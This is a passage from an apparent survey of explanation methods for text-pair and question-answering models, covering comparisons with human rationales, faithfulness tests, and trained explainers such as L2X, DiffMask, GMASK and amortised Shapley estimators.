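LIME did best among the methods that did not use human highlights, but it was thousands of times slower than attention. People highlighted 18.5% of premise words and 35.2% of hypothesis words, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 31 on the premise and 52 on the hypothesis. Plain attention scores lower than this on both, and only LIME and the trained model do better on the premise.

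The extra training terms encouraged the model to concentrate its attention on a few words and to select at least one word, but not every word, in each sentence. For neutral pairs, however, one term pushed attention away from the whole premise to match the e-SNLI rule. Some of the improvement could therefore come from matching the annotation instructions.

The model trained on the highlights had the highest scores, but it tended to pick words that people often highlight, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", instead of the words that mattered in the particular pair. Thorne and colleagues found that most of these common words weren't strongly associated with any label. A model can therefore get a high F1 score without identifying why a particular premise contradicts its hypothesis. Thorne and colleagues concluded that an explanation of an inference should consist of comparisons between words in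 the two sentences.

For question answering, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, compared integrated gradients with human rationales on SQuAD, using BERT and three older networks, BiDAF, QANet and DCN. They scored only the words in the passage, removed them in order of importance until the model's answer became wrong, and took the removed words as the model's rationale. The rationale averaged 7% of the passage for BERT and 16% to 22% for the others.

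Two annotators then marked the words they considered most important for 500 questions, and were told not to mark only the answer. They discussed their differences, and Ramnath and colleagues dropped any question on which the annotators couldn't agree. The table gives precision and recall in percent, first with the answer words included and then without them.

| Model | Precision, with answer | Recall, with answer | Precision, without answer | Recall, without answer |
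|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| QANet | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| DCN | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |

Most of the agreement between human and model rationales came from the answer itself. For a question asking what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, BERT's rationale was just "Nobel Prize". The human rationale also included her name and "first female recipient", which link the passage to the question.

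Ramnath and colleagues see a wide gap between the models' reasons and people's. But the low recall is partly due to their procedure. Once the words "Nobel Prize" are removed, a model can't select them, so its answer changes and the rationale ends there, even if the model also relied on "first female recipient". The low precision when the answer is excluded is stronger evidence of a gap, because it means people considered most of the other removed words unimportant.

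### Marking pairs of phrases

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) asked annotators to mark span interactions, which link a phrase in one text to a phrase in the other, rather than single words. Their dataset, SpanEx, has 7,071 pairs, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. Three professional annotators worked on each pair and knew its correct label. The dataset excludes FEVER claims that need several evidence sentences, because those would also require links within the evidence.

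Annotators linked phrases across the two texts at two levels. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they linked the long phrases "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking", and the short phrases "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". Each link also has a type, such as hypernym, where one phrase is more general than the other, and it matters which text contains the more general phrase.

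| Type of link | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "two young children" / "two kids" | Entailment |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | "French dinner" / "dinner" | Entailment |
| Hypernym in the premise | "a couple" / "two married people" | Neutral |
| Unmatched hypothesis phrase | nothing / "to catch a stick" | Neutral |
| Antonym | "one tan girl" / "a boy" | Contradiction |

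"Antonym" is used broadly here. The guidelines include "parent" and "child" as an example, so "guitar" and "banjo" would probably count too. The software added exact matches as synonyms and marked leftover phrases as unmatched.

The types come from natural logic, which works out entailment from relations between phrases without translating whole sentences into formal logic. In an entailment, every phrase in the hypothesis is a synonym of a phrase in the premise or a more general term for it. A single antonym is enough for a contradiction. A neutral hypothesis adds a phrase that is more specific than its counterpart in the premise or has no counterpart there. These rules have exceptions. For example, negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "Nobody ate dinner" entails "Nobody ate a French dinner" even though the hypothesis contains the more specific phrase.

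Ray Choudhury and colleagues also used the rules for quality control, returning any annotation that broke them. Antonyms were marked almost exclusively in contradictions because the rules didn't allow annotators to mark them elsewhere.

The annotators often chose different phrases. All three marked exactly the same phrases in only 11% of the short links in SNLI and 15% in FEVER, and in 24% and 33% of the long links. Many of these differences were small. Counting links as the same if their phrases share at least one word on each side raises agreement among all three annotators to 65% of the long links in SNLI and 68% in FEVER, but to only 20% and 33% of the short ones. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the annotators were giving complementary reasons.

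When all three annotators chose the same phrases, they usually agreed on the type. Fleiss' kappa was between 71 and 92, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. Knowing the label must have helped, because it ruled out some types. People agreed least about what makes a pair neutral. All three annotators marked only 23 (2%) of the 1,311 short SNLI links with the more specific phrase in the hypothesis, compared with 13% of antonyms and 21% of synonyms.

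### Do the models depend on the marked pairs?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues next tested whether four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, all fine-tuned for these tasks, rely on the pairs that people marked. They measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the pairs and divided the results by the number of tokens changed, because longer phrases have larger effects. They compared the marked pairs with pairs of one marked and one random phrase, and with pairs of two random phrases.

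The scores below are for long SNLI phrases and are averaged over models and annotators. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Label and link | Comprehensiveness: marked | Half random | Random | Sufficiency: marked | Half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, antonym | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Neutral, hypernym in premise | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
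| Entailment, hypernym in hypothesis | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Entailment, synonym | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.032 |

For contradictions and neutral pairs, the marked phrases do better on both measures. Short phrases scored even higher on comprehensiveness (0.215 for antonyms), but dividing by the number of tokens favours them, so long phrases give a fairer comparison with the random pairs.

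Entailment is the exception, since removing the marked phrases has less effect than removing random ones. This may be due more to the test than to the models. Deleting "women" from "Two women are running" and "people" from "Two people are running" turns both sentences into "Two are running", so the premise still entails the hypothesis. Deleting "women" and a random hypothesis word such as "running" instead leaves sentences that no longer match. The sufficiency scores don't have this problem, and on them the marked pairs do best for entailment too.

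Comprehensiveness is also a poor test of whether a model compares the two phrases. In the guitar example, removing "guitar" and "banjo" lowers the output by 1 in all three models. Removing "guitar" and an irrelevant hypothesis word lowers it by 1 in the both-words model, 0.5 in the additive model and 0 in the either-word model. Comprehensiveness therefore gives the marked pair no advantage in the both-words model, the only one that needs both words. Sufficiency gives the pair its largest advantage in that model, because keeping "guitar" and an irrelevant word gives an output of 0 there but 1 in the either-word model. The low sufficiency scores in the table are therefore the better evidence that the encoders use the two phrases in each pair together.

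Long phrases in FEVER are the other exception. For refuted claims, removing an antonym pair scored 0.045, less than removing either kind of random pair, and sufficiency was 0.015 for all three kinds of pair. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long phrases contain too many irrelevant words. Antonym phrases in FEVER averaged 6.5 tokens, and the short ones did better than the random pairs.

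The two versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters depended least on the marked pairs in refuted and not-enough-info claims. They also had much lower F1 scores on the FEVER part of SpanEx, 69% and 47%, while the other encoders scored above 81%. Across models, removing a pair had a larger effect when more annotators had marked it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the encoders share people's inductive bias, meaning that they tend to look for the same kinds of evidence. The results support the narrower claim that pairs people find obvious are often important to these models too.

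### Extracting phrase pairs from a model

SpanEx contains people's explanations. To produce similar ones from a model, Ray Choudhury and colleagues start from its attention weights, which link pairs of tokens. They then group the tokens into phrases.

The first step is to choose one attention head in the last layer. BERT's classifier calculates each label's logit from a vector $c$ that represents the whole input, using a list of weights $w$. The method divides both into one block per head and picks the head $j$ with the largest value of

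$$\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(c_{j,i})\,w_{j,i}.$$

This is meant to find the head that contributes most to the predicted label, though it ignores the size of the numbers in $c$. More seriously, BERT mixes the outputs of its heads before they reach the classifier, so a block of $c$ doesn't really belong to one head. Another version freezes the encoder, trains a new classifier with one adjustable weight per block, and picks the block with the largest weight.

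The second step builds a graph whose nodes are the tokens of both texts and whose link strengths are the attention weights. The method keeps only the links between a premise token and a hypothesis token.

The third step looks for communities, groups of tokens with stronger links to each other than chance would predict. It uses the Louvain algorithm, which was designed for large networks such as social networks. Every token starts in its own community. The algorithm then considers moving each token $i$ into a neighbouring community $C$ and calculates the gain

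$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,\Sigma_C^{\text{in}} + k_i^{\text{in}}\,\Sigma_C^{\text{out}}}{m^2}.$$

Here $k_{i,C}$ is the total strength of the links between the token and the community, and $m$ is the total for the whole graph. The other terms are the total strengths of the links that leave or enter the token ($k_i$) and the community ($\Sigma_C$). The second fraction is the strength expected if the links were random. The algorithm makes moves with a positive gain until none are left.

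For example, suppose "guitar" has a link of 0.4 to "banjo" and 0.1 to "woman", while "man" has a link of 0.4 to "woman" and 0.1 to "banjo". The strengths add up to 1. The links from "guitar" add up to 0.5, as do the links to "banjo", so the expected strength between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Grouping "guitar" with "banjo" gains 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, while grouping "guitar" with "woman" gains 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. The algorithm therefore groups "guitar" with "banjo" and "man" with "woman".

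Finally, the method joins neighbouring tokens in each community into phrases and pairs every premise phrase with every hypothesis phrase. Each pair's score is the sum of the links between its tokens, and the ranked list of pairs is the explanation.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues evaluated the top three pairs. Given only those phrases, the models kept their predictions much more often than with random phrases, and sufficiency was slightly better. But removing those phrases had less effect than removing random ones. The explanations were therefore often sufficient but not comprehensive, perhaps because the remaining text contained enough evidence for the label.

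Some of the extracted pairs were sensible, such as "One tan girl" with "a boy" for a contradiction and "ocean waves" with "beach" for an entailment. Others were not, such as "feeling" with "is", the top pair for sentences about a family enjoying the waves and a family at a restaurant. The method also doesn't identify whether a pair is a synonym, a hypernym or an antonym, and the phrases it extracts can begin or end in the middle of a real phrase. It also inherits the weaknesses of attention, although other methods that score token pairs could replace attention.

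### Different reasons for the same label

Recent studies show that people often give different reasons for the same label, although comparisons with human marks usually assume that there is one right set. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written explanations into eight types, such as word meaning, missing information and knowledge of social customs. One trained annotator applied the types to 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three explanations for the same label. For 613 pairs (61%), the explanations were of more than one type. The proportion was highest for entailment, at 78%.

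People can also highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example from *LiTEx*, two workers both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. An explanation that picked out the same words would match both workers' highlights but wouldn't show which reason, if either, the model had used.

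*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same types of reason to two datasets in which annotators chose their own labels and explained them. In VariErr, which has 500 MultiNLI items and four annotators, the average agreement on types was 0.76 when all four chose the same label and 0.50 when they chose three different ones. In LiveNLI, a smaller dataset, the figures were 0.62 and 0.54, so annotators who agreed on the label were only slightly more likely to give the same type of reason. Some annotators also gave the same reason for different labels. For example, when the premise didn't mention something in the hypothesis, one annotator chose neutral and another chose contradiction.

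Some of this variation reflects personal habits. In LiveNLI, 54% of one annotator's explanations relied on knowledge of how the world usually works, compared with 16% of another's. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a model to imitate each VariErr annotator's labels and explanations. Its explanations scored 53 out of 100 for semantic similarity to the annotators' own, compared with 51 for a simpler version. With four annotators and 50 test items, this is weak evidence about how predictable people's reasons are.

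The same person can reach the same label for different reasons. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of 225 SNLI hypotheses, first against a caption and later against the photo it described. For the 170 cases where the pattern of disagreement changed, they compared each person's two explanations, 850 pairs in all. People kept the same label and gave a similar reason in 234 pairs, and kept the same label but gave a different reason in 157. Some change was to be expected because the photos contained new evidence, but the result shows that a label is weak evidence of the reason behind it.

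Combining several people's highlights, as Thorne and colleagues did, can make a good explanation look incomplete. If one person marks "guitar" and "banjo" and another marks "man" and "woman", an explanation that recovers exactly the first person's words has a recall of only 50%. Comparing the explanation with each person's highlights separately and keeping the best score would avoid this.

### Agreement is not faithfulness

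Annotators explain why a label is correct, which may not be why a model predicted it. In e-SNLI and SpanEx, they were given the correct label and never saw the model. If a model predicts contradiction from "banjo" alone, a faithful explanation would highlight only that word, and its recall would be 50% because people marked both "guitar" and "banjo". An explanation that highlighted both words would match people's marks perfectly but misrepresent the model.

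Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured both agreement with human highlights and faithfulness to the model on 300 e-SNLI test pairs. For Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, the words with the largest gradients had an F1 score of 46 against human highlights, compared with 27 for random words. Yet masking those words never changed the model's label. Neither did masking the entire input, so the model was apparently giving the same label regardless of the text. After fine-tuning, masking the words with the largest gradients changed the label in 50% of cases, but their F1 score rose only slightly, to 50. Agreement with human highlights was therefore almost as high when the model ignored its input as when it used it. This comparison is complicated because the study measured agreement for the correct label and the effect of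 masking for the predicted one, and these often differed before fine-tuning.

The result was similar for Llama-3-8B, which did respond to its input. When Fayyaz and colleagues asked it to name the most important words, its choices had an F1 score of 43 against the human highlights. But masking the words it chose changed its label in 15% of cases, less often than masking random words (18%). After fine-tuning, masking the words that people had highlighted changed its label in 51% of cases, more often than masking the words selected by any of the explanation methods. Human highlights can therefore be a good guess about what a model uses, but only a test on the model can confirm it.

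## Can an explainer be trained instead of probing the model afresh each time?

LIME took 64 seconds to explain one inference pair in Thorne and colleagues' comparison, and it has to repeat all that work for the next pair. Learning can reduce this computation, but researchers use "learned" for two different procedures. One fits a mask to a single input, adjusting how much of each word to keep until only a few words preserve the prediction, and the mask can't be reused for other inputs. The other trains a network on many inputs so that it can explain new ones in a single pass. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation used in training is spread across all the later explanations.

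Only amortisation avoids probing the model afresh. A mask for one input is still a search, although gradients guide it.

### Selecting the most informative words

L2X, short for "learning to explain", is an early trained explainer. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a network to read an input and select the $k$ features that reveal most about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much the selected features $X_S$ reduce uncertainty about the label $Y$ that the model gives:

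$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X_S)}{p(Y)}\right].$$

This measure can detect words that matter only together. In the SNLI pairs to which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber added code words, one code word alone gives 0 bits of information about the label. If the three labels are equally common, the two code words together give $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. An explainer with $k = 2$ should therefore select both.

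Calculating $p(Y \mid X_S)$ for a real model is impractical, so L2X trains a second network, $g$, to guess the model's output from the selected words alone. The selector and $g$ learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y P_m(y \mid X)\,\log g(y \mid X_S)\Bigr],$$

where $P_m$ is the probability from the model under explanation. Apart from a constant, this quantity is never larger than the mutual information, and the two are equal if $g$ is perfect.

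Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier of film reviews averaging 231 words. When they hid all but the ten words L2X selected, the classifier's prediction stayed the same for 90.8% of the reviews. Excluding reviews they found neutral, people who saw only those ten words inferred the same sentiment as the classifier 84.4% of the time. On small artificial datasets, explaining 10,000 inputs took less time with L2X than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, even including L2X's training time.

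### Replacing information with noise

Information-bottleneck attribution adds noise to the model's internal representation instead of deleting words. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, take the numbers $R$ that an early or middle layer produces and mix each with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same average and spread:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon.$$

The number passes through unchanged when $\lambda = 1$ and is replaced entirely by noise when $\lambda = 0$. The method chooses $\lambda$ values to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$, where the first term is the error in predicting the label, the second is an upper limit on how much information gets through, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

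The scores are in bits. If $r$ is the distance of a number from its average, measured in standard deviations, its contribution to $\mathcal{L}_I$ works out as

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2}.$$

For $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.44 nats, or 0.64 bits. A location's score is the sum of the contributions at that location.

Schulz and colleagues propose a method for each kind of learning. Their Per-Sample Bottleneck fits $\lambda$ to one input in ten steps, with ten noisy copies at each step. Their Readout Bottleneck trains a small network on the whole training set to predict $\lambda$ from the model's internal representations. Both were developed for images, where the bottleneck methods beat ten others in five of six settings.

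A score of zero guarantees that the model doesn't need that part of the input to make its prediction. But as Schulz and colleagues point out, the model may still use that part when there is no noise.

### Reading the mask from the model's layers

DiffMask mainly addresses this gap between the input a model needs and the input it uses, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s, which it did almost perfectly. An exhaustive search for the smallest input that gives the same answer kept only a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so often.

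DiffMask attaches a small classifier to each layer of the model, and each classifier votes on whether to keep or mask each word. It can use only what the model has calculated up to that layer. A single vote against a word is enough to mask it, and a learned vector $b$ then replaces the word's embedding. If $z_i$ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a masked one, the new input is $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)b$. Training keeps as few words as possible, subject to a limit on how far the output may move:

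$$\min_{\phi,\,b} \sum_{x} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\bigl[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\bigr] \leq m \text{ for every } x.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the classifiers' weights, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $m$ is the most they may differ. In practice, this limit becomes a penalty whose weight adjusts during training.

For a large BERT model on SQuAD, DiffMask's classifiers in the higher layers masked more than 95% of the tokens, yet the model's prediction stayed the same more than 90% of the time. DiffMask generally kept question words until higher layers than passage words. It usually kept punctuation past the 17th of 24 layers, perhaps because punctuation marks where sentences end. When BERT gave a wrong answer, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which suggests that both answers were still candidates.

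De Cao and colleagues also used the question about where the Broncos practised, which Feng and colleagues had used for input reduction. An exhaustive search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", and dropped the whole question. DiffMask kept the question words, the verb "practice" in the sentences about both teams, and the other possible answers, including the Santa Clara Marriott, which the model took 13 to 16 layers to rule out.

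When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask to this one example instead of training it over many, the result resembled that of the exhaustive search. Amortisation therefore changes the explanation as well as the computation needed to produce it. A classifier that reads an early layer doesn't have enough information to identify which place will turn out to be the answer, so it has to keep them all. The drawback is that DiffMask may keep a word either because the model still needs it or because a very small classifier failed to detect that the model didn't.

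### Masks for groups of words

These methods all treat a pair of texts as they would a single text. GMASK, from the paper with the guitar and banjo example, instead keeps or drops words from both texts together. That paper is by a different Chen et al. from the group that designed L2X. GMASK fits a new mask to every pair, so it isn't amortised.

The method splits each word's mask into two random choices. One assigns word $i$ to a group $Z_i$ out of $t$ groups, and the other selects a single group $G$. The word stays in the input only if its group is the selected one. If $\phi_i(g)$ is the probability that word $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\psi(g)$ is the probability of selecting that group, the word's score is its overall chance of staying in:

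$$\theta_i = \sum_{g=1}^{t} \phi_i(g)\,\psi(g).$$

Suppose there are three groups with selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The group memberships below are invented.

| Word | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| banjo | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| man | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.19 |

For "guitar", the calculation is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59.

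GMASK learns these probabilities by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(y,\tilde{y}) - \gamma_1\bigl[H(\bar\phi^{\,\text{prem}}) + H(\bar\phi^{\,\text{hyp}})\bigr] + \gamma_2 H(\psi).$$

The first term is small when the model's output $\tilde{y}$ for the masked pair matches its original label $y$. $H$ is entropy, which is highest when probabilities are evenly spread. The middle term averages the words' group memberships separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and rewards an even spread in each, so that every group gets words from both. The last term favours putting most of the selection probability on one or a few groups. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma_1$ to 10 and $\gamma_2$ to 1.

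Random choices have no gradient, so the method uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, as L2X does. For options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_t$, it draws a random number $u_g$ between 0 and 1 for each option and calculates

$$c_g = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_g + s_g)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{h}\exp\bigl((\log p_h + s_h)/\tau\bigr)}, \qquad s_g = -\log(-\log u_g).$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, one $c_g$ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. For example, if two groups have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, random terms of 0.2 and 0.9, and a temperature of 0.1, their $c_g$ values are 0.05 and 0.95, so this draw picks the less likely group. Because the formula is smooth, it is still possible to compute how to adjust the probabilities during training.

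To limit the number of probabilities to learn, GMASK first runs a simpler method, IMASK, which learns a separate mask for each word, and keeps only the ten best words. The number of groups equals the number of kept words from the premise or from the hypothesis, whichever is smaller, so six from the premise and four from the hypothesis give four groups. GMASK then draws 100 to 1,000 masked versions of the pair and trains for up to 100 passes.

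The design suits simple comparisons, such as "guitar" with "banjo". With four groups and four hypothesis words, an even spread puts about one word in each group. But a relation among "both", "Germany" and "French" needs two question words in one group, which the middle term of the loss discourages.

Two words can also share a group without interacting. GMASK searches for words that are sufficient together, even if their effects are merely additive. In the additive model of the guitar pair, keeping both words gives a higher output than keeping one, which favors grouping them, just as in the both-words model. The final scores also don't show which words were grouped together, because words from different groups can have the same score if the groups are equally likely to be selected.

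Chen and colleagues compared GMASK with four other methods on e-SNLI and three datasets for paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. The table gives the results for BERT on e-SNLI. The perturbation score is the AOPC version of comprehensiveness for the top one to ten words. For the degradation score, they removed words once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. Higher scores are better on both measures.

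| Method | Perturbation score | Degradation score | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.221 | 0.188 | 13.41 |
| Information bottleneck, one input | 0.282 | 0.166 | 3.29 |
| IMASK | 0.292 | 0.369 | 0.62 |
| L2X | 0.310 | 0.303 | 0.02, after training |
| GMASK | 0.319 | 0.576 | 43.24 |

GMASK scores only slightly better than L2X on the perturbation measure, but its lead on the degradation measure is much larger. On the paraphrase datasets with BERT, it wins on both measures by wider margins. However, GMASK takes about 2,000 times as long as L2X per pair. At 43 seconds each, it needs 24 hours to explain the 2,000 e-SNLI pairs in the test.

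It did worse than the information bottleneck on two of the paraphrase datasets when used with an older network, the decomposable attention model. Its perturbation scores were 0.095 against 0.104 on QQP, which consists of pairs of questions, and 0.091 against 0.109 on MRPC, which has longer sentences.

Chen and colleagues take the strong BERT results as a sign that BERT relies on correlated words. The tests don't establish this, because they remove words one after another and don't cover the groups. They do show that GMASK ranks single words well. Chen and colleagues also compare explanations of a pair of questions about whether Vikings had horned helmets. Only GMASK ranked both "horned" and "horns" among its top four words, while two other methods highlighted a question mark. Chen and colleagues call highlighting the question mark untrustworthy, but this is a judgement of plausibility, since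 BERT may well have used it.

### Predicting Shapley values

A network can also learn to imitate a slow explanation method. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, did this for Shapley values, partly because Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, is unreliable. When they ran it twice on the same MultiNLI pairs with 200 samples and different random seeds, the two word rankings had an average correlation of only 0.24. With 8,000 samples the correlation rose to 0.76, but each pair took 89 seconds.

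They therefore took existing Shapley estimates based on 25 random orders of the words and trained a BERT model to predict them from the text. Once trained, the BERT model produces an explanation in less than 50 milliseconds without running the explained model. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the 25-order estimates on MultiNLI.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FastSHAP, an earlier trained explainer | 0.23 |
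| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.35 |
| Two random orders | 0.41 |
| Trained explainer | 0.42 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.60 |
| A second run with 25 random orders | 0.75 |

The trained explainer is fast but only about as accurate as averaging over two random orders. FastSHAP, which was designed for images and tables, did badly, partly because BERT's size left memory for only 32 samples per text.

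On restaurant reviews, the trained explainer reached 0.61. Yang and colleagues point to MultiNLI's smaller training set of 9,815 examples, compared with 25,000. The task probably matters too. They expected amortisation to work because different texts share important words, such as "delicious" in reviews. In an inference pair, however, the importance of a word like "guitar" depends on the other sentence.

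Precomputing the targets takes the most computation. Yang and colleagues measured 128 seconds per pair for 25 orders, so 9,815 pairs would take about 350 hours on one graphics card. The explainer can also provide a starting point for ordinary sampling. Adding five random orders to its scores raised the correlation to 0.57, compared with 0.55 for five orders alone, so the explainer's benefit shrinks quickly as sampling increases.

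More recent work uses language models as explainers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains one to predict whether removing certain tokens, such as a hint about the right option in a multiple-choice question, would change a target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. This task is closer to simulatability than to producing a list of scores. By contrast, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) replaces the separate explainer network with a linear model over attention weights.

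### Does the explainer learn the model's reasons or the task?

L2X trains two networks together, a selector that chooses input features and a second network that predicts the output from them. The selector can convey the answer through which features it chooses, rather than through what they contain. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was 96.0% accurate. The value of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, which the second network learned to decode.

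To expose this, they trained a separate network on images in which each pixel was kept with a probability of one half, so it could not learn the code. Given the pixels L2X selected, the network was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing among ten digits.

An inference explainer could do the same by predicting the label itself, then selecting "the" for entailment, "a" for neutral and a full stop for contradiction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal solution for two such networks selects at most one feature if each input has one definite label, there are at least as many features as labels, and each selected feature carries a penalty. SNLI meets the second condition because a sentence pair has far more tokens than the three possible labels.

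The two networks can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. In artificial data where one number decided which of two formulas produced the label, L2X selected that number in only 24% to 62% of cases. The selector can use the number to choose which formula's inputs to pass on, without passing on the number itself. In the astronaut question, "both" has a similar role, because it determines how to combine the two nationalities.

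Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predicting network only on random selections, independently of the selector. REAL-X always selected the deciding number. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% by its own measure and 86.7% with the separate network. They didn't test it on text.

This objection doesn't apply to L2X's film-review result, because the original classifier, which had not learned any code, made the predictions from the ten words. DiffMask, GMASK and the information bottleneck also give the masked input to the original model during training. The drawback is that these methods depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar input, and a mask may exploit quirks in that response, as those found by Hase and colleagues' random search apparently did on SNLI.

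Another problem with L2X is that its objective uses the model's outputs only for complete inputs. Suppose one model compares the two sentences and another reads only the hypothesis, but they give the same outputs for every pair in the training data. L2X would learn from identical data for both models, so it couldn't tell them apart. Its explanations would show which words are informative about the label rather than which words either model used. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also notes that L2X in effect trains a substitute for the original model, and that the mutual-information interpretation holds only under strict conditions. One condition is that the substitute gives the exact probability of each label given the selected features.

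### Masks that keep or drop, and rankings

A mask is trained to indicate whether to keep a word, rather than how much the word matters. If a prediction needs ten words, an ideal mask gives all ten a score of 1, even if changing one of them would affect the prediction far more than changing the others.

Ye and colleagues think this is why DiffMask's scores did poorly at predicting whether a model would change its answer to an edited input. On yes/no questions from HotpotQA, the predictions were right for 33 of 50 sets of edits (66%), compared with 32 (64%) using the model's confidence alone. On SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added, the figures were 57.6% with DiffMask and 58.3% with confidence alone. DiffMask typically gave high scores to many tokens, so the scores did little to single out the edited words.

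Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking directly. Each feature $i$ has one score $s_i$. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and keeps a fraction of each feature,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c_k)}},$$

choosing $c_k$ so that the fractions add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives fractions of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The same scores must work for every budget, so the training has to put the most useful features first. Earlier methods needed a new mask for each budget, which made them about 50 times as expensive in Arora and colleagues' comparison.

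The method came first on a public benchmark for finding the parts of a language model that perform a task, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, it ranks internal components such as attention heads, and it uses one ranking for a whole task. Explaining text pairs means scoring words, which differ between inputs, so a network would have to predict new scores for each pair.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network of this kind for images, which takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Including training, the network takes less total time than the slowest of three other methods after about 1,200 explanations, but less than the fastest only after about 19,000. For someone who wants to understand a few dozen predictions, fitting a mask to each input is likely to be faster.

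## Can a model be made to decide only from what it selects?

L2X and DiffMask look for the words that an existing model uses, and they may pick the wrong ones. A select-then-predict model is meant to avoid this problem by predicting only from the words it highlights. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks these words, called the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only the rationale and makes the prediction.

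Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two networks together without showing them any human rationales. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $y$ be the correct output, and let $\hat{y}(z)$ be the predictor's output for the selected words. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\hat{y}(z)-y\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

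The first term is the prediction error. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The third adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the middle of a text, selecting two neighbouring words adds $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, and selecting two separate ones adds $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$.

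Lei and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, where drinkers rate appearance, smell and other qualities separately. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. Of the words chosen by attention weights, 81% came from such sentences.

They also tried a task with two texts, finding similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users. The selector shortened each question separately, and the model then compared the shortened versions. Using about 12% of the words worked slightly better than using the full question bodies (mean average precision of 54.6 versus 53.0). Using only the titles worked better than either, at 60.0.

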